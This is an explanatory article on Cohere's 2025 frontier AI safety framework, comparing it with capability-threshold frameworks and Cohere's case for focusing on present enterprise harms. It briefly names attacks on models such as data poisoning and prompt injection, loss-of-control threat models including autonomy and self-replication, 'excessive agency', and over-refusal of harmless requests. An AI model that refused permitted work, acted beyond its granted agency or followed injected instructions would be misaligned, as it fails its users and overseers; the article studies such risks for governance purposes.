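# Cohere's Secure AI Frontier Model Framework and its focus on enterprise risk

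## Cohere, frontier safety frameworks and the Seoul pledge

The Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, published on 11 February 2025, describes how Cohere, a Canadian developer of large language models, finds, reduces and tests for the risks of its AI systems. Nine months earlier, around an international AI summit in Seoul, the company had joined fifteen others in promising to publish how it would handle severe risks, such as help with mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control over AI systems. Most developers that kept the promise named, in advance, levels of dangerous ability at which they would add safeguards or stop, but Cohere did not. When it announced the framework, Cohere (2025) wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks" but on the practical problems that businesses and governments face today.

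### The company and its customers

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) traces the company's roots to Google Brain, an AI research group at Google. Gomez, the chief executive, co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design underlying today's large language models. According to a profile in Observer, Frosst came from Google Brain's Toronto office, where Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who now warns of AI's dangers, hired him in 2016 as one of his first researchers.

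Cohere sells to organisations rather than consumers. Its customers use the models for customer support, supply chain management, extracting financial information, analysing legal agreements and answering staff questions about company policy. In a press release of 29 October 2026, Cohere (2026) named the banks RBC and TD Bank, the telecoms company Bell Canada, Fujitsu and PwC among its 300 customers. It claimed to have twenty times as many customers as a year before, which implies that it had only about fifteen then. Cohere reports that its annual recurring revenue was $240 million in 2025 and grew by 165% in the year to September 2026. Government work is a growing part of its business. BetaKit's *Cohere to open third Canadian office in Ottawa* mentions a contract with the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, and a partnership with the defence company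 Thales to bring Cohere's AI agents to the Canadian Armed Forces for naval and maritime support.

Many of Cohere's enterprise customers want private deployment, where they run the model on their own servers or in a private cloud. With an ordinary chatbot, every request goes to the developer's machines, where the developer can log it, filter it or cut off the user. A bank that runs a Cohere model inside its own network keeps its data there, and Cohere cannot see what the bank's staff do with the model. Some installations are air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. Cohere also releases some open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run or alter.

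Cohere markets this arrangement as "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country or an organisation controls for itself. The pitch got a boost in mid-June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two of the newest models of Anthropic, an American developer. Anthropic took both models offline for every user until the department lifted the order on 30 June. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, told Observer that the company had received a "huge number of inbounds" from companies and governments that had noticed how dependent they were. That month, Fortune (2026) reported Gomez's argument that democracies should stop renting critical AI from a handful of foreign providers.

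Cohere's main generative models belong to the Command family, to which it added Command A+ in 2026. It also sells more specialised models, including Embed 5 and Rerank 5 for searching a company's documents, Parse 5 for reading them, and Transcribe for speech. Customers can build AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence) on North 2, a platform Cohere markets as running wherever they keep their data. *North Mini Code* introduced the company's first open-source model for agentic coding, which has 30 billion parameters. Cohere's range in late 2026 therefore goes somewhat beyond the summarising and question-answering that made up the company's February 2025 description of customer use.

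### The merger and the money

On 24 April 2026, Cohere announced that it would combine with Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company once seen as Germany's great hope in AI. By then, Aleph Alpha had shifted from building frontier models to making software that helps organisations use AI (Marchandon, *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*). Both companies call the deal a merger, but The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* treats it as an acquisition in substance because Cohere's shareholders are to receive about 90% of the combined company.

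Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed a definitive agreement to combine on 16 September 2026. Cohere said the deal still needed final regulatory approvals, and that the combined company would keep the Cohere name, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. There is no sign that the deal had closed by late November. On 27 November, *Cohere und Aleph Alpha*, on the German investors' site Aktiencheck, still referred to Cohere as Aleph Alpha's future owner.

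Investors valued Cohere at about $7 billion in September 2025. Thirteen months later, the company announced the first close of a funding round in which it hopes to raise up to C$7 billion, at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of US$20.5 billion, which excludes the new money. The two valuations are compatible, since adding the full US$5 billion of new investment gives about US$25.5 billion, or C$35.7 billion at the exchange rate implied by the size of the round. Cohere declined to say how much of the target investors had already committed. Schwarz Group, the German retail group that owns Lidl, leads the round, and Nvidia is among the returning investors.

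Two governments are also becoming part-owners of Cohere. Canada has agreed to invest up to US$1.14 billion. Germany plans to pay a symbolic one euro for a stake with extensive special rights, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere*. A spokesman for the German digital ministry described guarantees on competitiveness, jobs, research and investment in Germany.

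Cohere's own language makes its place at the frontier of AI sound clearer than it is. The Seoul commitments define a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models in existence. Cohere's *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), a written submission to American legislators, introduced the company as a "frontier foundational model developer" whose models compete with those of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Goldman judged in April 2026 that Cohere had struggled to keep pace with the American leaders, which have spent billions on talent, chips and data centres. A company whose models trail the leaders has some reason to say that the gravest risks will appear elsewhere first. But Cohere put "frontier model" in the title of its framework, and its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, says that part of the new money will pay for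 the computing infrastructure to train "frontier‑level enterprise models".

### Frontier safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The idea came from METR, a non-profit research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), it introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. When METR first compared these policies in August 2024, all those it studied relied on capability thresholds.

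A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. To set one, a developer starts with a threat model, which is a plausible path from what an AI model can do to a very large harm. The most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths and sets its threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause the harm.

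The developer then tests its models against the threshold, typically before release and often during training. Testers have to draw out the most a model can do, because a weak test would make it look safer than it is. When the results approach the threshold, the developer must apply the safeguards it specified in advance. These include stronger protection of the model's weights against theft and measures to stop users from misusing the dangerous ability. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer holds the model back. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

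For example, the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, sets two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help novices, people with only a basic relevant technical background, create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI then may not deploy the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use connected tools and equipment to complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even during development.

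Researchers use the term "uplift" for the added ability a person gains from a model compared with other tools. For its "High" level, OpenAI measures uplift against the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a new model cannot pass merely because rival models or OpenAI's own previous model already offered the same assistance.

Developers differ in how strictly they apply the method. Microsoft uses qualitative levels, which it defends as more flexible while the science of risk assessment is young. xAI and Magic, a developer of coding models, rely on numerical benchmarks. Magic's levels were illustrative, and it committed to working out detailed evaluations before deploying frontier coding models. Thresholds have also moved from voluntary policy into regulation. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they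 use to identify catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

### The pledge made in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments widened an effort that three companies had begun. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks for evaluating and managing severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Four more companies have joined since. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the twenty signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI,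 Zhipu AI and 01.AI. They include firms from China, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and France as well as North America. The pledge is voluntary, and no regulator enforces it.

Compliance was patchy. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. It did not count IBM's summary of its existing governance practices or Samsung's framework for AI that runs on its devices.

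### A framework without thresholds

Cohere met the deadline by publishing its framework on the last day of the Paris summit. It called this the first published version and said it would keep updating the document. It presented the framework as part of its industry commitments, including those from Seoul. The framework has five parts, ranging from identifying risks to working with outside researchers. Its first principle is to concentrate on evidenced risks, Cohere's term for risks that are "known, measured, or observable".

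Cohere's framework is an outlier among the twelve that METR compared. It contains four of the nine common elements METR identified, the fewest of any framework: protection of model weights, safeguards on deployment, accountability, and a process for updates. METR found capability thresholds in every framework except those of Cohere, NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Naver. It also found no conditions in Cohere's framework for halting a release or halting development. Most developers list biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks among the threats they cover, while METR's entry for Cohere lists malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Counting elements is a crude measure, since it records whether a topic appears and not how well the developer deals with it, and METR warns that the policies reflect distinct approaches. Still, Cohere's framework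 covers the protection of a model and its users in daily operation but lacks the elements needed to determine when a model has become too dangerous to release.

Cohere's first principle confines it to risks supported by evidence, which gives it little reason to set capability thresholds. Such a threshold marks an ability that a model may not yet have and that could lead to a harm nobody has yet seen. Cohere argues that risk depends on who uses a model and for what, and that a supplier to banks and hospitals should focus on the leaks, insecure code and unfair decisions those customers face. The objection is that the signatories in Seoul promised frameworks for severe risks, and that a developer that waits to observe such a risk may learn of it only after releasing the model.

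## What the framework says and what it binds Cohere to do

The Secure AI Frontier Model Framework is a nineteen-page document that Cohere labels version 1.0. Most of it describes work the company already does to secure its systems and to keep its models from producing harmful text or code. Its firmest rule is that a new model may launch if tests show no significant worsening compared with the models Cohere launched before. Cohere also briefly explains why it does not set thresholds for catastrophic risk.

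### The three principles

Cohere sums up its approach in three principles. The first is to focus on risks supported by evidence. The second is that risks are "assessed in context", so the company judges a risk by how Cohere and its customers use a model, not by the model alone. The third is that risks are "holistically managed", which means Cohere's staff build risk management into models and systems as they develop them.

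Cohere words the first principle in two ways, using "measured" in its announcement and "measurable" in the framework's section on assurance. "Measurable" is broader because it includes risks that nobody has measured yet. Under that wording, a model's ability to help with a weapon might count as evidenced as soon as a good test for it existed, before anyone had been harmed. Cohere does not say which meaning it intends, though the harms it goes on to assess are all familiar ones.

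The second principle reflects what business customers want. According to Cohere, they consider a model "safe for use" when it is both safe, meaning it does not produce harmful output, and secure, meaning nobody can breach the systems and data around it. Cohere therefore adopts the usual information security goals of keeping data confidential, accurate and available. It adds that its products should not harm people, communities, organisations or wider society. Taken literally, that last aim covers every kind of severe harm, but Cohere applies the framework to a much narrower set.

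### Where Cohere looks for risks

Risk identification, the first of the five components, begins with the model. Cohere uses "model capabilities" to mean both the tasks that language models do well and their inherent limitations, while other developers generally use the phrase for what a model can do, including things they don't want it to do. For example, a model generates text from statistical patterns, and outdated or unrepresentative training data can lead it to produce hateful, violent or sexually abusive content.

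Cohere says it focuses on risks with a high likelihood of arising from these strengths and limitations. It considers severity only at a later step, so it could exclude a rare but disastrous harm before assessing how bad it would be. However, Cohere does not apply this filter strictly, since two of the four harms it later assesses are ones it rates as unlikely.

It sorts the risks that come from models into two categories:

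- **Malicious use**, where someone sets out to do harm, for instance by generating content for cybercrime or child sexual exploitation.
- **Harmful output in ordinary use**, where nobody intends harm but an inaccurate answer, say, damages a person or a group.

The next step covers risks to Cohere's systems, for which the company relies on established security sources. One is a list of core vulnerabilities in language-model applications, published by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs another, ATLAS, which is a public database of attacks on AI systems. Cohere's staff also model likely threats, partly by reviewing how customers use its products.

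Cohere says these methods can identify data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from), model theft, and inference attacks, which extract private information through a model's responses. They also cover injection attacks, in which someone plants instructions in text that the model will read, and manipulation of the model's output. Catalogues of such attacks on AI systems help Cohere defend its models, but they are not designed to measure how much a model would help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen.

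### Four harms, rated by likelihood and severity

Cohere then considers how likely and how severe a harm would be when businesses use its models. It separates harm to individual users, such as exposure to violent content, from harm to society. Its examples of societal harm are models that consistently fail particular demographic groups and large-scale privacy violations caused by insecure code or malware. The table below restates the four cases Cohere works through.

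| Harm | Cohere's example | Intent | Likelihood and reason | Severity and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcome | A model summarises CVs for human resources managers who are hiring | Unintentional | High: a large body of research documents the problem | High: a person may lose a job opportunity, and at scale whole groups suffer |
| Insecure code | A model writes code for developers who manage a company's private data | Unintentional | Medium to high: a vulnerability may enter the company's code | Medium to high: it depends on the flaw and the data, and a severe flaw exposes the company to cyberattack |
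| Child sexual abuse material | Someone prompts a writing assistant for stories that contain it | Malicious | Low: employers typically control how staff use internal tools | Very high: children can suffer extreme physical and psychological harm |
| Malware | Someone prompts a model for code that could spread malware | Malicious | Low: employers typically control how staff use internal tools | High to very high: victims may face financial loss, identity theft or psychological harm |

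Cohere calls the ratings illustrative, and they contain no numbers. It does not define the line between medium and high or explain how likelihood and severity combine into a priority. A high rating for both does not trigger any particular safeguard. The reasons given for the ratings also vary in strength. For example, a large research literature shows that discriminatory output is a well-known problem, but a bank cannot learn from it how often its own CV summaries will be unfair.

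Cohere gives both malicious uses a low rating because businesses usually restrict what staff may do with company tools. The ratings therefore depend on customers' controls, which Cohere often cannot inspect. Cohere acknowledges that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. It gives no separate ratings for its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an employer's oversight.

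The CV example also fits awkwardly with Cohere's Usage Policy, which its customers must follow. The policy prohibits using Cohere's services to make automated decisions about individuals in employment, education, healthcare and several other fields, but it exempts back-office uses such as document summarisation. A tool that summarises CVs for a human manager appears to fall within the exemption, even though Cohere rates the resulting discrimination as likely and serious. A manager who reads only the summary is poorly placed to catch its errors, although Cohere may be assuming that a human decision-maker will do so.

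### Safeguards

The second component, risk assessment and mitigation, starts with Cohere's own security. Cohere layers its controls so that an attacker who gets past one meets another, an approach called defence in depth. The controls include real-time monitoring of networks and devices, multifactor authentication, role-based access rights, and "just-in-time" access, which staff receive only when they need it. Cohere restricts internal access to unreleased model weights even more tightly, but gives no details. It aligns this programme with SOC 2 Type II, a standard for auditing whether a company's security controls work over a period of time.

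Several other developers tie the strength of their security to what a model can do. According to METR, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, matches four security levels to capability thresholds. Security at the highest level should withstand even state-backed attempts to steal the weights. Cohere instead describes one set of controls for every model, with extra limits on unreleased weights.

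For private deployments, Cohere ships its models in containers, software packages that hold a program and what it needs to run. Cohere updates the containers with security fixes and supplies new ones when customers find flaws. Before a significant release, an independent company runs a penetration test on the containers and models, which is an authorised attempt to break in. Many customers start with Cohere's online interface before moving to a private deployment, so Cohere tests that interface's security too.

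Cohere aims to prevent harmful output in the languages its customers work in, make models respect the limits that customers set, and reduce over-refusal. Customers set these limits through a feature called Safety Modes. An educational publisher that needs accounts of violent historical events might choose the "contextual" mode. An employer giving a model to a large workforce might choose "strict", which prohibits profanity, explicit content and violence. Cohere evaluates whether its models stay within the chosen mode.

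Over-refusal occurs when a model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one and declines it. Cohere treats this as a performance fault and sometimes as a harm in its own right. A model that refused to summarise non-English CVs more often than English ones, for instance, would disadvantage some applicants, so Cohere does not assume that more refusals make a model safer. The company also has a commercial reason to keep refusals low, since its customers want models that complete their tasks.

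Cohere then applies its safeguards to the four stages of a model's life:

- **Preparing data:** It tracks where training data came from and who can reach it, and it rebalances datasets that represent some groups poorly.
- **Training and testing:** Red teams from several disciplines try to make the model fail, and Cohere consults experts in the relevant subjects.
- **Deployment:** Blocklists, classifiers and human reviewers look for attempts to create unsafe output. Other filters look for injected instructions.
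- **Later improvement:** Cohere continues to evaluate the model, studies how people use it and invites outsiders to report security flaws.

Cohere lists "excessive agency" as a deployment risk, using OWASP's term for an AI system with more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires. This is the closest the framework comes to addressing the loss of control that other developers plan for. The most relevant measure in the same part of the document is a set of "air-gapped" safeguards that prevent unintended network calls. Cohere does not describe a test of how a model behaves when it has too much freedom.

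Cohere's options for dealing with misuse after release depend on where the model runs. When Cohere can see how customers use a model, it monitors for malicious prompts and revokes access for accounts that abuse its systems. When a customer runs the model privately or on another company's platform, Cohere works with the customer to make sure they understand their own responsibility for monitoring.

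The Usage Policy gives Cohere the legal power to restrict, suspend or terminate access once it learns of a violation. The policy prohibits child abuse material, malware, and activities related to producing or selling weapons. But the framework does not commit Cohere to testing whether a model could help customers produce or sell weapons.

### Why Cohere declines catastrophic-risk thresholds

The third component is risk assurance, the checks that give Cohere and its customers confidence that the safeguards work. Cohere first describes the approach of developers that focus on catastrophic or severe risks, such as radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication. These developers set thresholds and assess risks that are "speculated to arise" when a model gains certain abilities, such as carrying out research on its own or helping to create biological threats. Cohere says they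 deem a model's risk unacceptable once it reaches the specified level.

Cohere's account of thresholds leaves out the step of preparing safeguards. Under the OpenAI rules that METR quotes, a model at the "High" level can still go on sale once its safeguards are ready. Leaving out this step makes thresholds seem more like a ban on certain abilities than they usually are.

Cohere accepts that long-term risks deserve consideration, but it argues that the research on them uses immature methods, lacks transparency and often does not explain clearly how a model's abilities would lead to harm. It says that studies of biological risk focus on access to information and neglect the other steps an attacker would have to complete. It adds that these studies do not systematically compare language models with other sources of information, such as the internet.

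The passage ends with a call for better methods, and Cohere then says its own assurance work will stay focused on risks that are known, measurable or observable today. Cohere does not commit to developing these better methods itself. It also does not say what finding would persuade it to set a threshold, so readers cannot tell whether its refusal to set one is provisional or permanent.

### How Cohere decides to release a model

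Cohere's chief executive delegates to the Chief Scientist the final decision on whether a product is safe, secure and ready for customers. Cohere says the decision is based on final evaluations and tests, but it does not require the Chief Scientist to publish the reasons. It also describes no appeal and no role for the board. METR credits the framework with an accountability provision, and naming one officer at least makes clear who must answer for a release.

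Before that decision, Cohere evaluates models throughout development, using both public benchmarks and its own tests. As a launch approaches, its modelling organisation comprehensively evaluates performance and safety. One of the benchmarks is BOLD, which tests for bias in text that a model writes freely, and Cohere says it publishes the results. Red teams test the model during development and again after launch.

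Under the no-regression rule, Cohere considers a model safe and secure to launch when evaluations and tests "demonstrate no significant regressions" against versions it has already launched. It calls this its "bright line" for deciding that a model is acceptable. If tests reveal a regression, staff must investigate and mitigate it before deployment.

If a new model produces insecure code more often than its predecessor, Cohere should fix the problem before launch, but a model that does so equally often passes, however high the rate. The rule therefore sets no absolute level of safety. It is also less clear than Cohere suggests, because the company does not define "significant", list the tests that count or say which earlier version is the baseline.

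The collection of tests can grow, however. In one exercise, red teams found weaknesses in how a model followed safety instructions when their wording changed. Cohere turned the data into a robustness evaluation and ran it on later versions. A weakness found in one model can therefore become part of the standard for its successors, but only if someone thinks to look for it.

The framework gives outside organisations a definite role only in security. An independent company carries out penetration tests before major releases, but Cohere says only that red-teaming exercises "may include" outside parties. Its examples are NIST, the American standards agency, and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit group that tests AI systems. Customers can add their own tests before they launch a product built on a Cohere model, and Cohere offers to help them meet any extra requirements. A bank may therefore apply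 a stricter standard than Cohere does, but the framework does not require any customer to add tests.

### Publishing, research and outside review

The fourth component, transparency, mostly lists documents that customers can consult, including descriptions of each model, evaluation results, known limitations and guides to safe use. A published disclosure policy also protects researchers who report security flaws. The fifth component, research, describes the company's research lab, then called Cohere For AI, which supported a community of more than 3,000 researchers and offered grants of subsidised access to Cohere's models.

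Cohere also contributes to security guidance through OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Coalition for Secure AI, of which it is a founding member. It says it cooperates with government AI safety institutes, for example by submitting its public models to benchmarks and red-teaming exercises. This cooperation could give Cohere evidence about dangerous abilities. But Cohere does not promise to give the institutes a model before release, and the framework gives their findings no role in the release decision.

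At the end of the document, Cohere thanks researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies AI and society, for giving feedback on the framework. It does not report their comments or say what it changed in response. The acknowledgement shows that outside specialists read the framework, but it is not evidence that they endorsed Cohere's decision to leave out thresholds.

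### Promises, practices and aims

The framework mixes statements of very different strength, and Cohere does not label them. They fall into three groups:

| Kind of statement | Examples from the framework |
|---|---|
| Promises about future conduct | Update the framework as best practices develop; judge each significant new version by the no-regression rule; mitigate regressions before deployment; have outsiders test the security of major releases |
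| Descriptions of current practice | Layered security controls; limits on access to weights; red teaming; Safety Modes; revoking abusive accounts; the Chief Scientist's authority; research grants |
| Statements of intent | Minimise over-refusal; help build a responsible AI ecosystem; make sure that the safety of its products benefits society more broadly |

Only the promise to update the document is clearly in the future tense. The other entries in the first row are in the present tense, but Cohere words them as general rules for releases, so they cover models it hasn't built yet. The present tense is common in such documents. OpenAI, for example, uses it in its rule on models at the "High" level.

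A statement is more likely to bind a company if it names an event and a consequence. OpenAI's rule delays deployment if a model reaches the level, and Cohere's rule on regressions requires more work before launch if a regression is significant. Most statements in the second group lack that structure. Cohere could end its research grants or change its red-teaming methods without breaking a promise, although the document would then be out of date.

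The statements of intent are even weaker. For instance, nobody could show that Cohere had failed to help build a responsible ecosystem, because Cohere sets no measure of success. Its aim of reducing over-refusal is measurable, but Cohere gives no target.

### What the framework leaves out

Cohere's framework has no severe-risk threshold, so it doesn't require stronger safeguards at any level of ability in biology, cyberattack or autonomous action. Its harm table lists malware as a type of output to prevent, but sets no level of skill at which the company would treat a model differently.

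The framework also lacks halting conditions. The nearest equivalent is the regression rule, which can delay a launch if a model does worse than its predecessor on Cohere's tests. The rule would not delay a model that became more useful to an attacker but scored as well as its predecessor. By contrast, Meta's framework, as quoted by METR, commits Meta to stop development if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk.

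The framework has no review date either. Cohere does not commit to updating it every year, after a serious incident or before a major new model. METR also does not credit it with a schedule for evaluations, or with a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. Cohere deserves partial credit for the schedule because it tests models before launch and conducts red teaming afterwards, but it does not provide the concrete timelines METR looks for. The second omission matters more for a company that relies on comparing new models with old ones, because a weak test could make both look harmless.

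### Revisions and later additions

No version after 1.0 has appeared where Cohere would be likely to announce one, and Cohere has not publicised any change to the principles, the harm ratings or the release rule. In December 2025, METR listed the framework as published with no update, while it marked the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as updated. Cohere's blog posts on secure AI had announced no revision by early June 2026. In mid-August, Cohere still listed the framework on its legal page, without a version number. Cohere could still have edited the framework without announcing it.

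The same legal page has a separate entry called "Cohere's AI Governance Approach". It probably corresponds to *Building trust in AI* (2025), a Cohere blog post published on 10 December and subtitled "Cohere's approach to AI governance". Cohere says the post describes the frameworks, practices and policies that guide the development and use of its models. The page lists the entry alongside the framework, the Usage Policy, Safety Modes and the technical documentation for Cohere's models, and Cohere does not present it as a replacement for the framework. The Usage Policy is older than the framework. Cohere last updated it in November 2024 and still had that version online in September 2026.

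In June 2025, after publishing the framework, Cohere announced that it had been certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001, a newer one for managing AI (Cohere, 2025). It also lists SOC 2 Type 2 and the British government's Cyber Essentials scheme among its credentials. Such certificates give customers evidence that a company has orderly processes and follows them, but none of them sets a limit on what a model may be able to do.

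The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI could matter more. In July 2025, Cohere announced in *Secure and responsible AI for Europe* (2025) that it intended to sign. The European Commission lists the company as a signatory in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In July 2026, Cohere (2026) confirmed that it had signed, and it also signed a second code, on the transparency of AI-generated content. It signed that code's section for companies that provide AI systems, which covers matters such as marking AI output.

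The requirement for measurable risk tiers comes from the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies whose models carry "systemic risk" under the AI Act, but it does not say whether Cohere is one of them. If a Cohere model were classified this way, the company would need measurable risk tiers, which version 1.0 of its framework lacks, or another way to show that it complied with the law.

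## Cohere's case for putting present harms first

Cohere makes the case for its approach in the framework and in interviews and essays that go back to 2023. Its founders argue that AI's dangers are mostly familiar, that they depend on how people use a model, and that debate about human extinction distracts from them.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put together from these sources, the argument has six premises:

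1. The danger of a model depends on who uses it, for what purpose and with which data. (Empirical)
2. Safety effort is limited, so time spent on one risk is lost to others. (Empirical)
3. Developers can measure present harms, such as insecure code, and reduce them. (Empirical)
4. Forecasts of catastrophic capability rest on immature methods. (Empirical)
5. Regulated customers already demand security and legal compliance, so a supplier has to provide them. (Empirical and commercial)
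6. Effort should go where the evidence is. (Value judgement)

Cohere concludes that it should work on the harms its customers face today and should not set thresholds for catastrophic ones.

The claim that context matters has the most support. Cohere describes uses such as finding patterns in a manufacturer's internal reports to make production safer, and analysing market data in a workspace built for the financial sector. Someone using such a tool works under an employer's rules, whereas a public chatbot is open to anyone. In September 2023 Aidan Gomez, the chief executive, told Axios that organisations adopting AI have some expertise in it, while the general public might not. But a model's abilities matter too, because they limit the harm it can do, while context affects how much of that harm occurs.

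Gomez made the argument that effort is scarce most clearly in June 2023, when he called it an "absurd use of our time and the public's mind space" to spend all of it debating extinction (Mollman, 2023). He was talking about public debate, where one subject can crowd out another. This argument is weaker for a company's testing programme, because a company can hire more testers, and testing how well a model attacks software helps assess the risk of both everyday cybercrime and large-scale attacks. Cohere does not say what tests for severe risks would cost or what it would have to give up to run them. Its latest funding round also makes money less of a constraint than it was in 2023.

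Present harms can be measured, but some much more easily than others. A tester can scan the code a model writes and count the known flaws. To count unfair summaries of job applications, testers first have to agree on what a fair summary is, and the result for one employer may not apply to another.

Cohere supports its criticism of catastrophic-risk research partly by citing a paper on biological risk. The criticism dates from February 2025, so later studies could overturn it. If researchers cannot reliably estimate how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe, they also cannot be confident that the likelihood is low. According to Mollman, Gomez made such a forecast himself when he judged a takeover by a superintelligent AI exceptionally improbable.

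The commercial premise is plausible. Nick Frosst, another founder, says in BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls* (2026) that regulations cover most of the data that makes language models useful. A bank that wants to use such data needs a supplier that can protect it, and a leak would harm the bank directly. The bank has less reason to ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because most of the victims would be strangers. Customer demand therefore helps explain why so much of Cohere's framework is about security, but it is a poor guide to risks for people who are not party to the contract.

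Even if all the empirical premises are true, the conclusion depends on the value judgement. Suppose one harm is certain to affect 1,000 people a year, while another has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of affecting a million. The expected number of victims is the same. Someone who wants effort to follow evidence would start with the harm that is already visible. Someone who goes by expected harm would treat the two alike, and someone especially concerned about irreversible losses would start with the rarer one. More data would improve the estimates but would not settle which rule to use.

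### What Gomez and Hooker said before the framework

Gomez had made most of the argument by the autumn of 2023. That March, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of AI systems more advanced than GPT-4, a model from OpenAI. Gomez dismissed the idea as "not plausibly implementable" in an interview with the Financial Times, which Mollman summarised. He named two risks that he thought more pressing:

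- **Bot farms**, which could flood social media with fake accounts and make an opinion look like a consensus. Gomez wanted the main platforms to verify that their users were human.
- **Medical advice** from chatbots that make things up. Gomez said nobody should deploy such a system without a doctor's oversight.

Neither is among the four harms that Cohere rated in its framework two years later, each of which it described as it might arise in a company's own tools. Cohere still focused on present harms, but the ones it chose were closer to its customers' concerns.

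Gomez's comments to Axios in September 2023, after Cohere had joined a set of voluntary commitments at the White House, are the closest forerunner of the framework. He said AI was "not new risk, it's very amplified existing risk", and gave misinformation, large-scale phishing and data privacy breaches as examples. He argued that regulation should focus on the most likely risks, and that the most useful rules would specify the safeguards needed for particular uses, such as medical or legal work. He acknowledged that clear rules would benefit Cohere commercially by making it and its customers more comfortable deploying models. He also said that much of what bad actors could do with open-source models was "very real", though Cohere now releases open-weight models itself.

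Gomez was still sceptical when he spoke at the Collision technology conference in Toronto in June 2024. He expected AI to take a while to "exceed human capabilities uniformly", and doubted that science-fiction scenarios would follow if it did, according to The Canadian Press' *Cohere co-founder ‘skeptical’ of AI creating sci-fi doomsday scenarios*.

Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, made a more technical argument that summer. In her essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, she criticised rules that identify risky models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act contains such a rule, as did a 2023 American executive order. Hooker argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at a given scale.

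Her argument supports Cohere's doubts about forecasting, but not its decision to do without capability thresholds. A compute threshold uses the size of a training run as a stand-in for danger, while a capability threshold relies on tests of the model itself. If size predicts ability poorly, developers have more reason to test for ability directly.

### Frosst on artificial general intelligence

Frosst has been the most consistent sceptic at Cohere. Much of his argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. In February 2026 he told a conference at Toronto's Vector Institute, an AI research centre, that language models would neither destroy humanity nor eliminate all jobs. He called the technology "super useful" but "not a god inside a computer". When he asked who in the audience thought language models posed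 an existential threat, only a few people raised their hands. Frosst said many more would have in 2023. A show of hands at one conference is weak evidence of expert opinion, and it doesn't show whether the experts are right. BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric AI* also quotes Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, who found the company's focus on customers' returns rather than AGI "refreshingly pragmatic".

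Frosst gave his reasons in Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* in September 2026. He does not expect current technology to produce AGI "anytime soon", because language models are unlike human minds and improvement mainly makes them better at what they already do well. His main example is programming, where AI tools have automated the easy parts but Cohere and other companies keep hiring engineers for architecture and judgement. He publicly disagrees with Geoffrey Hinton, his former mentor, though he thinks Hinton's warnings are worth having.

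Frosst's argument applies to some severe risks more than others. If language models are not on the way to general intelligence, a takeover by a system that outthinks people becomes less likely. But a model does not need general intelligence to help a criminal find a flaw in a hospital's software. It only needs to be good at one kind of work, and Frosst himself says models are already good at parts of programming.

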